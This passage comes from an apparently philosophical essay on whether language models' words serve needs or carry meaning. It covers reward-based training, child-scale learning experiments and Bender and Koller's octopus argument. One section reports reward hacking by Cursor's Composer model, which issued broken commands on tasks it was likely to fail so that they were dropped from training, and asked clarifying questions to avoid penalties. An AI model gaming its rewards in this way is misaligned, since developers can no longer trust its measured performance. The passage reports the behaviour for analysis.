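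Lambert derives the best possible solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model starts out answering the pancake question with "You need milk" half the time and with a lecture on the history of pancakes the other half, and the short answer scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained model would give the short answer 73% of the time, which is also how often people prefer it. Lowering β to 0.25 would raise that to 98%.

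At this stage, what the model writes affects what it will tend to write later, but not what it reads next. Lambert notes that in standard preference training, the next prompt comes from a list the developers have prepared, whatever the model answered. The model might get a score for "You need milk" and then a prompt about insomnia. When a toddler says "milk", her father answers her, and she has to deal with his answer.

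Training a model on people's preferences mainly benefits those people and future users who share their tastes. As a side effect, it tends to make the model's answers longer. Lambert attributes this to average users often preferring long answers to terse ones. If so, some of the extra sentences are there because readers liked longer answers, regardless of whether the model gained anything from them.

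Preference training doesn't always use the model's own words. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. These answers can come from any source. In 2025 the developers of two openly documented models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the "preferred" answers from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and the "rejected" ones from a very small Qwen model, so their models learned from comparisons between two other models' answers.

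The model being trained can also be the judge. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek's developers dropped the conventional reward model and had the model itself assess answers against written criteria, with a small amount of human annotation. They trained its judging and its answering together. The developers still chose the criteria, though this might look more like a model acting on standards of its own.

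### Task training

When a task has a right answer, developers can replace the judge with a program that checks the response. In one of Lambert's examples, a model has to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The program finds the final answer in the model's response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code on test cases. Developers sample several responses to each question, adjust the weights to make the ones that passed more likely, and repeat this, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

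*DAPO* (2025) describes one such training system, which gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. The system also drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The model still starts from people's writing, but nothing in the training objective keeps it close to that writing.

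The working that a model writes before its answer may run to thousands of tokens, and in the primes example the check ignores all of it except the final number. Yet the working affects which answer the model goes on to give, so training favours whatever working tends to end in 77. These words are useful mainly to the model itself, at a later step in the same task. Similarly, an agent on a long task may have to replace the record of what it has done so far with a summary, and *SuffiCE* (2026) proposes giving each summary its own reward. Such words do something for the model, at least if helping it complete a task counts.

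When a model is trained as an agent, its words also affect what it has to deal with next. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending training from single responses to multi-step tasks. In its software tasks, the model inspects logs, runs tests, edits files and submits a fix, and the reward depends on the outcome. If it tries to open a file that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and has to carry on from there. This is much closer to the toddler with the juice than anything in pre-training.

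Such training is now routine. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers using a computer terminal, office work, software engineering, search, chat and safety. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers kept the same training methods and put nearly all their effort into better tasks and environments, which they credit with essentially all of the improvement. Prediction still took up most of the computing for DeepSeek R1, the model that popularised this approach in early 2025. Lambert reports that its reinforcement learning used about 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pre-training, and that reinforcement learning's share has been growing since.

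A released model's abilities may also come from other models' successes. For DeepSeek-V4, the developers used rewards to train specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one final model to match more than ten of them. The final model writes its own text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. This stage selects for agreement with the specialists, which had earlier been rewarded for getting answers right. The final model is somewhat like the person who got "crepuscular" from a dictionary, except that a teacher also corrects her sentences.

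### Deployment

After training, developers normally leave the weights unchanged and let people use the model. The words are now the model's own in the plain sense that software picks each token from the model's probabilities and nobody has written the answer in advance. They also have consequences, since the cook may buy milk or reply that she is vegan. If she says she is vegan, the model's next answer will probably suggest oat milk, because her message is now part of the text the model is continuing. If she starts a new conversation, the model will suggest cow's milk again, unless the chatbot has stored a note about her.

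Even within a conversation, a model may lose some of what it wrote. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-V4's system deletes the reasoning behind previous answers whenever the user sends a new message, though it keeps all earlier reasoning when the model is using tools.

Companies can use records of conversations in later training, sometimes soon after the conversations take place. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with Composer, its model for writing code. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the code edits of a model trained this way survived in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. With a model like this, even a user ignoring an answer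 can affect later versions.

Composer works partly by issuing commands to other software, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. The model began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because then the failure didn't count against it. Later it began asking users clarifying questions where it might have made a risky edit, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases. The clarifying questions show that what a sentence means can differ from why training selected it. "Which of these files do you mean?" is a request for information in English, whoever produces it, but training favored some of these questions because asking them avoided a penalty.

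### Why a reward is not yet a need

In training, a reward is only a number that determines how the weights will be adjusted. A model doesn't need rewards to keep functioning, so premise 2 isn't false just because a model's words can earn rewards and avoid penalties. This applies to Composer too, although Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" the trick with the broken commands, which can make it sound as if it was looking after itself.

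Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and it learns by trial and error to switch the heater on when the room is cold. If the room stays cold, the thermostat gets no reward but keeps working, while the people in the room suffer. The thermostat needs electricity, but its reward is unrelated to that need.

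A language model needs electricity and working chips, and failing a test takes away neither. Failing doesn't necessarily change the model, either. DeepSeek-V4's specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra both learned by a method that scores each attempt at a problem relative to other attempts at the same problem. Nemotron 3 Ultra made sixteen attempts at each problem. If all sixteen fail, none scores better than the rest, so the method doesn't adjust the model. The same is true if all sixteen succeed. So if the model needed to stay as it is, failing every time would meet that need as well as succeeding every time.

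Children's rewards are not always things they need either. A child likes a drink with artificial sweetener even though it doesn't feed her, and the babbling infants in the previous section got only a reply. But a child does need food, and people presumably evolved to like sweet things because sweet things have usually been food. With a language model, the developer decides what to reward, which can be anything from a correct sum to a cheerful tone, and nothing guarantees that the reward has any connection with what the model needs.

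The better objection is that companies withdraw models that perform badly. Cursor, for instance, releases an update only if it does well enough in testing. A model may therefore have to be useful to keep running, much as a dairy cow has to give milk for the farmer to keep her. This comes closer to a need, but anyone who makes this objection has to say what has the need. Unlike the cow, a withdrawn model can be stored on a disk for years and run again exactly as before. And when an update passes Cursor's tests, it replaces the version that earned the rewards.

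This doesn't rule out a language model having needs. Suppose a company made a model pay for its own computing out of what users paid for its answers, and shut it down permanently when the money ran out. Its words would then help to keep it running, and premise 2 would be false of it. But it is hard to believe that its word "milk" would begin to mean something when the billing changed. If so, the problem is with premise 1, at least when "need" is used in its strict sense. The evidence about toddlers suggests widening "need" to include wants. A critic who does this can't defend premise 2 by relying on the difference between reward and need, and has to show that training on rewards doesn't give a model any wants. Whether such training gives the model's inner states a content of their own is a separate question.

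### The four stages compared

When a toddler says "milk" and gets some, she is the one who speaks, benefits and learns from it. In the training and use of a language model, usually no single person or system does all three.

| Stage | Are the words the model's own? | Do they have consequences? | Who benefits? | Does the result change later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No, they come from existing text | The model's guesses affect its weights but not the text | The developer and later users | Yes, through the weights |
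| Preference training | Usually, though some methods use other models' answers | They earn a score but don't affect the next prompt | The developer and users who share the judges' preferences | Yes, through the weights |
| Task training | Yes | They earn a reward and, for agents, change what the model faces next | The developer and later users; the model's working also helps it finish the task | Yes, through the weights |
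| Deployment | Yes | Yes, for the user and the rest of the conversation | Mainly the user | Within the conversation; beyond it, only through stored notes or later training |

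## Experiments that let models learn words by using them

A toddler who says "milk" can learn from what her father does next, but it is hard to measure how much. Researchers would not raise one child with replies and another without. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, also point out that any one child gets several kinds of feedback at once. Language models are easier to study because researchers can train two copies on the same text, have one of them also produce words and get responses, and compare the two.

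If using words matters to learning them, a model that uses them might learn them sooner, become more grammatical, or get better at saying things that fit the situation. The experiments support these three benefits to very different degrees. They test only whether a model learns something from using words that it doesn't learn from reading, and none of the three benefits is evidence that it means anything by its words. A child who learns "milk" late means as much by it as one who learns it early, and apt, grammatical sentences can come from a phrasebook, which doesn't mean anything by them. A model that gained nothing from practice might still mean something by its words.

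Most of the models are child-scale, meaning researchers train them on roughly as many words as a child might hear. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) cites an estimate that a child hears about 60 million words by age five, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words. Beuls and Van Eecke think that comparing a child's word count with a model's is close to meaningless, because a child hears words in situations and a model gets only text. Nearly all the experiments below supplement the text with some kind of response, but not with a situation.

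### Learning words sooner

In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) trained a small student model with the help of a teacher model. Both used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but the student started untrained and the teacher had finished 100,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The student learned mainly by predicting text. After every three steps of prediction, the student completed a sentence from its first five tokens, and the teacher completed the same sentence as a demonstration. Both completions received a reward, and training pushed the student towards whatever scored higher.

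To set the reward, a third model estimated from each completion how many training steps its writer had gone through. The reward was log(n̂/n), where n̂ is the estimate and n is the student's actual number of steps, so the student was rewarded for writing like a model with more training than it had. If a student at step 500 writes the way models usually write at step 5,000, it gets log 10, or about 2.3 in natural logarithms. If it still writes that way at step 50,000, it gets −2.3.

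Ma and colleagues tested how well each student model predicted a word wherever it occurred in new text. They counted a word as learned once the student's average surprisal for it (−log₂ of the probability the student gave the word) had fallen halfway from its highest value to its lowest. They compared four kinds of student, training each five times. The table gives approximate results on the BabyLM collection, which has under 100 million words of text, for words that young children typically know.

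| How the student learned | Steps to learn a typical word |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 850 |
| Prediction and its own attempts | 720 |
| Prediction and the teacher's demonstrations | 300 |
| Prediction, attempts and demonstrations | 130 |

This is a large effect on speed, but the students that only predicted text had caught up in vocabulary by the end of training, after 10,000 steps. Ma and colleagues then prepared both kinds of student for a set of comprehension tests. Those that had only predicted text averaged 67.2, and those that had also practised with a teacher averaged 67.5.

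The student's own attempts helped little without the teacher's demonstrations, but better text alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Ma and colleagues also trained a student to predict the same attempts and demonstrations without any rewards, and it learned no faster than a student that predicted ordinary text. This comparison is a little unfair, since a beginner's attempts are poor training text. The student seems to have benefited from seeing good examples together with a signal that they were better than its own attempts.

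Practice also seemed to matter more for some words than for others. Students were better at predicting grammatical words, and predicates such as "go", the more often they had used them in their own attempts. For nouns such as "milk", how often the word had appeared in the text mattered more. These are only correlations, but Ma and colleagues suggest that a learner needs contact with the world, which the students lacked, to learn what nouns mean.

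This student was hardly using words to do anything. It finished sentences that nobody needed or answered, and its score didn't depend on whether anybody understood them. Ma and colleagues warn against applying their results to children, who get far fewer demonstrations. The experiment shows that practice with a good teacher can speed up learning, but not whether having a purpose would add anything.

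### Better grammar

Fourtassi (2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". Parents rarely correct a child's grammar outright, but they are probably more likely to ask "Hm?" or "What?" after a garbled sentence than after a good one. A child could therefore learn some grammar from being misunderstood. Mitja Nikolaus and Fourtassi tested this idea with language models in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*. They trained models on speech to children, then rewarded them for utterances that were unlikely to prompt a request for clarification. These models produced more grammatical utterances than models trained only on the speech.

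Liu and colleagues extended the method to other ways parents respond. They pre-trained tiny models on up to ten million words that caregivers said to children, taken from CHILDES, a large collection of recorded conversations. They also trained reward models on the same recordings to predict how a caregiver would respond to a given utterance. A caregiver might reuse the child's sentence pattern (answering "I eat" with "Mommy eats too"), say something close in meaning to what the child said, react warmly, acknowledge the utterance with an "okay", or ask what the child meant. They then trained a separate model on each reward, had each model generate up to 10,000 utterances at a time, and used an automatic classifier to estimate how many were grammatical.

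| Response that the training rewarded | Change in share of grammatical utterances, after 1 million words of pre-training | The same, after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Not asking for clarification | +5.0 points | +3.1 points |
| Acknowledging the utterance | +1.7 points (not significant) | +1.7 points (not significant) |
| Reacting warmly | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
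| Staying close to the child's meaning | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |

Each comparison is with the same model before it got any rewards, and the figures are adjusted for utterance length. Liu and colleagues explain the first result by noting that adults reuse a child's sentence pattern more readily when it is a good one, whether or not they mean to teach her.

The last result is more surprising, because infants in the pointing experiments seemed to want adults to talk about whatever they were pointing at. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents also stay close to a child's meaning when they rephrase her mistakes. A parent who hears "he a lion" may well answer "Yes, he's a lion", so rewarding such answers also rewards the mistake. The model produced "he a lion" after this training. But its vocabulary was also more varied than under the other rewards, so a response that a child enjoys may help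 her learn words but can be a poor guide to grammar.

None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on standard grammar tests. These tests use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one respect so that only one is grammatical, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. A reward aimed at grammatical errors did raise the scores, but its reward model was trained on the same sets of sentences that the tests use. This result shows that the method can teach grammar, but not that parents' responses contain enough information to do so.

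Liu and colleagues admit that a model can produce more grammatical sentences without knowing more grammar. They cannot yet tell whether their model learned more grammar or just learned to avoid the sentences it gets wrong. After the training that penalised requests for clarification, its output included "i don't know" and "can you see it?", which are unlikely to puzzle a parent. A speaker could avoid most misunderstandings by repeating such phrases, without learning any more grammar.

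Rewarding a model for being intelligible gives a similar result. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues pre-trained a model on about 725,000 words of speech to infants, then had it hold 25-turn conversations with Google's Gemini. Gemini played the parent and rated how easy each of the child model's remarks was to understand, from 0 to 100. The ratings rose during training, and the remarks became more like those of real children. But the model did no better at grammar. In a test with made-up words, such as choosing between "two wug" and "two wugs", it got 5 of 11 items right before the conversations and 4 afterwards. On a test of word meaning, which involved finding the odd one out among words like "mommy", "banana" and "baby", its score went from 51% to 52%.

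People may differ from models here. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) cites experiments by Felicity Frinsel and colleagues in which people needed feedback to master the more complex structures of an artificial language. These structures resembled the English choice between "gave the book to John" and "gave John the book". Feedback helped whether it told participants they were right or wrong. But "wrong" is much clearer than "Hm?", so the difference in results may come more from the feedback than from the learners.

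### Saying something that fits

For *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a model only on conversation, since that is where children mostly encounter language. The model learned to predict ten million words of talk between children and caregivers, in runs of three turns with the speakers labelled. They compared it with a model from the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, trained on the full BabyLM collection, which contains many other kinds of text.

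The dialogue model was poor at grammar. On one large set of minimal pairs, it chose correctly 56% of the time, against 72% for the comparison model and 50% for guessing. It did better than the comparison model, by 64% to 58%, on a test of conversation that involved telling a child's real reply to a parent's remark from a random reply of the same length. The model gained this advantage in apt use by predicting other people's conversations, before it had taken part in any.

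Padovani and colleagues then tried to improve the model in two ways. First, they trained it on 18,000 pairs, each with one real and one random reply to a parent's remark, to prefer the real reply. Its score on new pairs rose to 68%. Second, they had the model write its own replies and rewarded it using one of four measures: how many words the reply shared with a larger model's answer, how close it was in meaning to that answer, a larger model's rating of the reply, or the probability a larger model assigned to it. All the versions trained with these rewards scored between 61% and 64%, slightly below the original model.

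The model improved by comparing replies that it hadn't written, and got slightly worse by writing its own. We would expect the opposite if using words were the main way to learn to use them appropriately. However, the first kind of training closely resembled the test, while the second was unstable, and the researchers had not searched for its best settings. The result therefore counts against these particular rewards more than against practice in general.

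An experiment by Lennart Stöpler and colleagues (2025) comes closer to ordinary communication, because the reward depends on what the words enable a listener to do. As Padovani and colleagues describe it, one model summarises a passage, and a second model has to answer a question about the passage using only the summary. The first model gets a reward if the answer is right, though it has no use for the answer itself. If the passage is a pancake recipe and the question is what to mix with the flour and eggs, a fluent summary that leaves out the milk gets no reward. The training changed how the first model wrote but didn't improve its scores on linguistic tests.

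Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, report a much larger benefit in storytelling. They pre-trained a model, saved copies of it at several points, and had each copy write about 331,000 stories, always from the same opening about a faraway land. A larger model, Llama 3.1, gave every story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity, and stories also earned a bonus for length. After this practice, a copy pre-trained on 90 million words scored higher than one pre-trained on 500 million words that had no practice. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of prediction.

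This comparison makes practice look better than it should. The million words include only those the student received, and it wrote some 20 million more itself. The practice also took about twice as much computing time as all of pre-training. Since the collection contained only 90 million words, the 410 million extra words were repeats of the same texts. Llama 3.1, which judged the stories at the end, had also supplied the rewards, so part of the gain may come from learning what Llama 3.1 scores highly. Even so, the student clearly learned something from feedback on whole stories that it learned much more slowly from rereading.

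The student also had to know a fair amount first. A copy that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, which earned the bonus, but Llama 3.1 still gave the stories almost no points. Mayer Martins and colleagues put the minimum between 20 and 50 million words. Infants similarly listen for months before they say anything.

Storytelling left grammar scores almost unchanged, as did most of the rewards above. It did raise the model's accuracy at entity tracking (keeping track of what has happened to things in a text) from 30.3% to 33.1%. Mayer Martins and colleagues plausibly think this is because telling a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects. But in the experiments by Padovani and colleagues, three of the four rewards for conversational replies raised accuracy on the same kind of test by about as much or more, without any storytelling. The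 fourth, which rewarded sharing words with a larger model's answer, cut accuracy roughly in half. It is hard to be confident that a three-point gain reflects a skill that stories in particular teach.

### Taking part and looking on

Someone in a conversation produces words, gets replies and sees the situations in which people use them. Feher (2024), in *The role of interaction in online language learning*, tried to separate the effects of these experiences on people learning an artificial language in an online game. Some used the language to communicate with a computer partner, some were passively exposed to it, and the rest saw it used in an exchange but took no part.

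Those who took part learned best and, surprisingly, those who looked on learned worst. Passive learners did better than the onlookers even when Feher tested them in an interactive exchange, which the onlookers had seen before and the passive learners had not. Feher concludes that providing a context for the words is not the main benefit of interaction, at least online. This result counts against the view that a text-only learner lacks only the sight of language in use. It also resembles the experiment in which infants learned Mandarin sounds from a live visitor but not from a video.

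These learners already spoke a language and knew they were playing a game, so they were not much like infants. They also had no need for the artificial language beyond doing well at the game. If taking part helped them, it did so without serving a need in the strict sense.

It is debatable whether a chatbot takes part in anything during preference training. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues argue that this training is an idealised form of the feedback people get in conversation. They think it brings a model into line with a community's expectations, much as conversation does for a child. They tested the idea on two old versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one with preference training and one without. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The dog with the cats", where the nearby plural often leads people to choose "are" by mistake.

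Across nine types of sentence, the untreated model's pattern of errors had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04), while the pattern of the model with preference training correlated strongly with theirs (0.86). But on phrases like the one about the dog, the model with preference training was only 28% accurate, compared with 97% for the untreated model. If preference training caused these differences, it made the model's errors more like people's but also made the model less grammatical.

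That is a big assumption, since the two models may also have differed in other ways. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they doubt that feedback is why people make these slips. They suggest that the slips were already in the training text and that raters unknowingly favoured answers containing them. If so, the similarity reflects what the raters liked and gives little reason to think that feedback works the same way in people and models. Preference training is also not much like a conversation, because the model gets ratings for its answers but no replies.

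### Whose success it is

In all the experiments on models, the researchers decided what would count as success. Beuls and Van Eecke use the example of a shop to explain why this is difficult. The number of times the shop's door opens is a good sign of how busy it is, but if the owner pays employees for each opening, they may spend the day opening and closing the door. Beuls and Van Eecke doubt that anyone can devise a measure of human communication that a learner could not exploit similarly. The model that wrote longer stories without writing better ones is a small example of this problem.

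A thirsty toddler who asks for milk gets none until somebody understands her, and nobody had to decide that going without milk would count as failure. Xu and colleagues make much the same point about their own experiment. They rewarded their model for being understood, but a child often wants to be understood only in order to get something else, such as a drink of water. They suggest that future models should have more complex motivations of their own.

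A critic can therefore fairly object that these experiments left out what matters, because no model had anything at stake. But the critic can't then also cite the disappointing results on grammar as evidence that models without needs are bound to learn badly, since the experiments never compared a model that has needs with one that doesn't.

### Agents that build up a language

The models described so far all learned words that already meant something in English, however the models used them. Artificial agents can also develop their own signals. In a signalling game, one agent sees something and sends a signal, and a second agent has to act on that signal, for example by choosing the right object. The researchers reward both agents if the second chooses correctly. The signals mean nothing at the start, but over many rounds the agents can settle on a shared code.

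Beuls and Van Eecke want artificial agents to learn language the way they believe children do, by communicating in particular situations. They borrow two terms from Tomasello. Intention reading is working out from the situation what a speaker means, and pattern finding is noticing what different utterances have in common. Suppose a child hears "bear gone" as her toy bear disappears. At first she can only guess that the whole phrase goes with what she has just seen. When she later hears "ball gone" as a ball rolls out of sight, she can work out that "bear" and "ball" name the toys, and that "gone" after any name means the thing has disappeared. If someone then says "gimme bear", she already knows "bear" and can guess what "gimme" means.

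These guesses can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish two-year-old who heard adults say "goed weekend" (have a good weekend) when they parted at the day-care centre. The child began to say it at home when leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. On their account, a learner corrects such guesses through use: pairings of words and meanings that lead to successful exchanges get stronger, and those that hinder them weaken or disappear. They argue that agents that learn this way gain a different kind of knowledge from a language model's, because they learn each expression together with its meaning and purpose.

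The agent keeps a word because the word has worked in its own exchanges, so this fits the learning-history reading of "serves" better than anything else in this section. But success in an exchange, like a reward in training, doesn't have to meet any need of the agent's.

Invented signals are a problem for the idea that a machine's words can only borrow their meaning from people. Suppose two agents have settled on "wabo" for milk, so that when one sends "wabo", the other picks out the carton. No human community ever used that word, and the agents can keep using it successfully when nobody is there to interpret it. If shared, reliable use is enough for conventional meaning, "wabo" means milk between these two agents, even though neither needs milk. But their successful use of the word doesn't settle whether either agent *means* milk by it.

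## What can be learned from text alone

Agents in a signalling game can at least pick out the carton of milk, but a language model in pre-training gets only text. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that no system can learn what words mean from text alone. Their argument concerns what the training data leave out. Neither the argument nor the two main replies to it involve the learner's needs. One reply is that words already refer to things through their history of use, and the other is that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another.

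### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent, which is something outside language that a speaker is trying to convey or get done. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression, on their account, means recovering i from e. For example, "Is there any milk?" can be paired with the intent to find out whether there is milk or to get someone to pour some.

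A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same in every context. Here s is roughly linguistic meaning, while the speaker's intent i is close to speaker meaning. Listeners use an expression's conventional meaning and what they know of the situation to work out what the speaker intends. Conventional meanings must connect with something outside language, for instance by giving people a way to test whether a sentence is true.

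The argument is that a learner given only text can learn neither M nor C. To learn a relation between form and something else, a learner needs some signal about that other thing, and text, being form, contains none.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. He handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say at such moments. A may be satisfied, but only because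 she makes sense of the reply herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus's reply would then show A that he didn't understand her, if she survived long enough to notice.

Bender and Koller make their octopus lonely only to move the story along, but his loneliness matters to the argument from needs. He wants company, and his messages get him some. "Cool idea, great job!" serves that need much as babbling serves an infant whose parents answer. Bender and Koller still deny that he understands the message. Like Searle's man in the Chinese Room, he has needs but lacks understanding, so someone who accepts their argument does not yet have a reason to accept the argument from needs.

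### Where the octopus was supposed to fail

Bender and Koller make a claim about whether text-only systems grasp meaning. They also predict what such systems will be able to do, and that prediction has turned out largely wrong.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, for advice on facing a bear. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They thought such sums were beyond any pure language model. But GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, also learned only by predicting text, and after a few worked examples it added two-digit numbers with almost no mistakes. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They can also work out what a short program will print, which Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to ask of a system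 that had only read code.

Today's chatbots, however, learn from more than text. Many learn from images, and developers train them further on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Bender and Koller explicitly accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that go beyond form, such as labels marking which sentences follow from others. A modern chatbot's success therefore doesn't refute them. GPT-3's ability to do sums is harder to dismiss, because GPT-3 learned from text alone.

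The prediction seems to have failed partly because they expected the octopus to need a stored reply for every possible message, and people keep saying new things. A learner without room to store replies has to find something more general. Søgaard (2025) makes this point in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* about language models, most of which can memorise only a small fraction of their training text and so have to guess the rest.

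Readers can also learn a great deal about the world from text. The octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas a model's training text includes encyclopedia entries on coconuts and stories by people who have met bears. Bender and Koller consider a version of this objection. Public Java code includes unit tests, which list inputs to a program alongside the outputs it should give, so a learner could work out what the code does. They reply that this would work only if a developer had equipped the learner to recognise tests. But training on prediction already favours a model that connects a test's input with the output printed next to it, even if nobody has told it what a test is.

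Bender and Koller's claim about meaning has held up better, partly because they are prepared to separate it from performance. They discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest we could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Searle would agree, and the position is consistent. But if even perfect translation would not be evidence of understanding, it is hard to see why their imagined octopus's failure to help someone fend off a bear should be evidence against it, so the argument has to rest on what text contains.

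Bender and Koller also appeal to children, who do not pick up a language from television. They mention Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes and did not learn German. This is evidence about how children learn, but a few years of television contains very little language compared with the trillions of words in a language model's training data, and a machine need not learn as a child does.

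The claim that text has no signal about anything outside language is too strong. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that people can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text that models train on, so the text may reveal a good deal about those concepts. They also cite work in physics showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single quantity over time. These examples show that people can learn about things the data doesn't directly record, but they don't prove that text reveals enough.

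### Luke, Peano and the ants

Even if a model never learns what "milk" means, the word on the cook's screen may still refer to milk. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask whether such words do refer. Bender and Koller's argument is about learning and does not directly address this question.

"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" describes a picnic at which ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. If what Luke said is false *of Peano*, then his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

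Suppose Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that makes the same mistake. He has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. So neither his beliefs nor his experience can connect the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that the word's history connects them. People once gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached Luke through the article. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that something outside the speaker's head fixes what the word refers to.

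Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet people here were talking about H₂O and people there about XYZ, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it. A speaker can also rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

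Suppose a language model trains on Luke's article and prints the same false sentence. The usual objection is that the model has only ever had access to symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people have used these symbols to refer to things, and that a speaker can use a word to refer without knowing that history. In the pancake exchange, "milk" could refer to milk because the people who wrote the recipes used the word for milk.

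Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community in the right way, as Luke does and the ants do not. Models use words much as other members do, which counts in their favour, but perhaps a member must also intend to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against making this requirement so demanding that young children would fail it, since children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have a child's modest, implicit intention, and they note that somebody might say it requires consciousness or goals of one's own. Somebody who says this could bring back the argument from needs as a condition on membership.

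The surrounding sentences usually settle what an ambiguous word means, which is one answer to the worry that only the speaker's intention can. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", for example, the kiwi could be a fruit or a bird. Researchers can also often tell which sense is meant by looking inside BERT, an early language model from Google, where the patterns of activity for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. The same should be true of "milk" the noun and "milk" the verb.

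Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano, which suggests that someone so isolated can still refer to things. But Izzy is a person, and he wants to get out. The argument from needs treats this difference between him and a language model as decisive, and because Izzy does have needs, his case can't show whether they matter.

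### Does a model join the chain?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that models inherit reference from their training text. Koch makes this harder to show by assuming that models have no mental states, and limits the claim to what the words refer to, leaving aside what a model might intend to refer to.

Kripke's chains seem to require an intention at every link, because each speaker has to use the name as the people she got it from did. Green reports that Koch considers two readings of this requirement. On the strict one, a speaker must explicitly intend to use the name in the same way, which few speakers ever do. On the looser one, she must merely not intend to use it *differently*, so a model without intentions meets the requirement automatically. Something still has to keep the use of the name steady from one link to the next, and Koch thinks a model's design does this, since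 developers build models to use words as they are used in the training text. Koch extends the argument from names to kind terms, which should include "milk".

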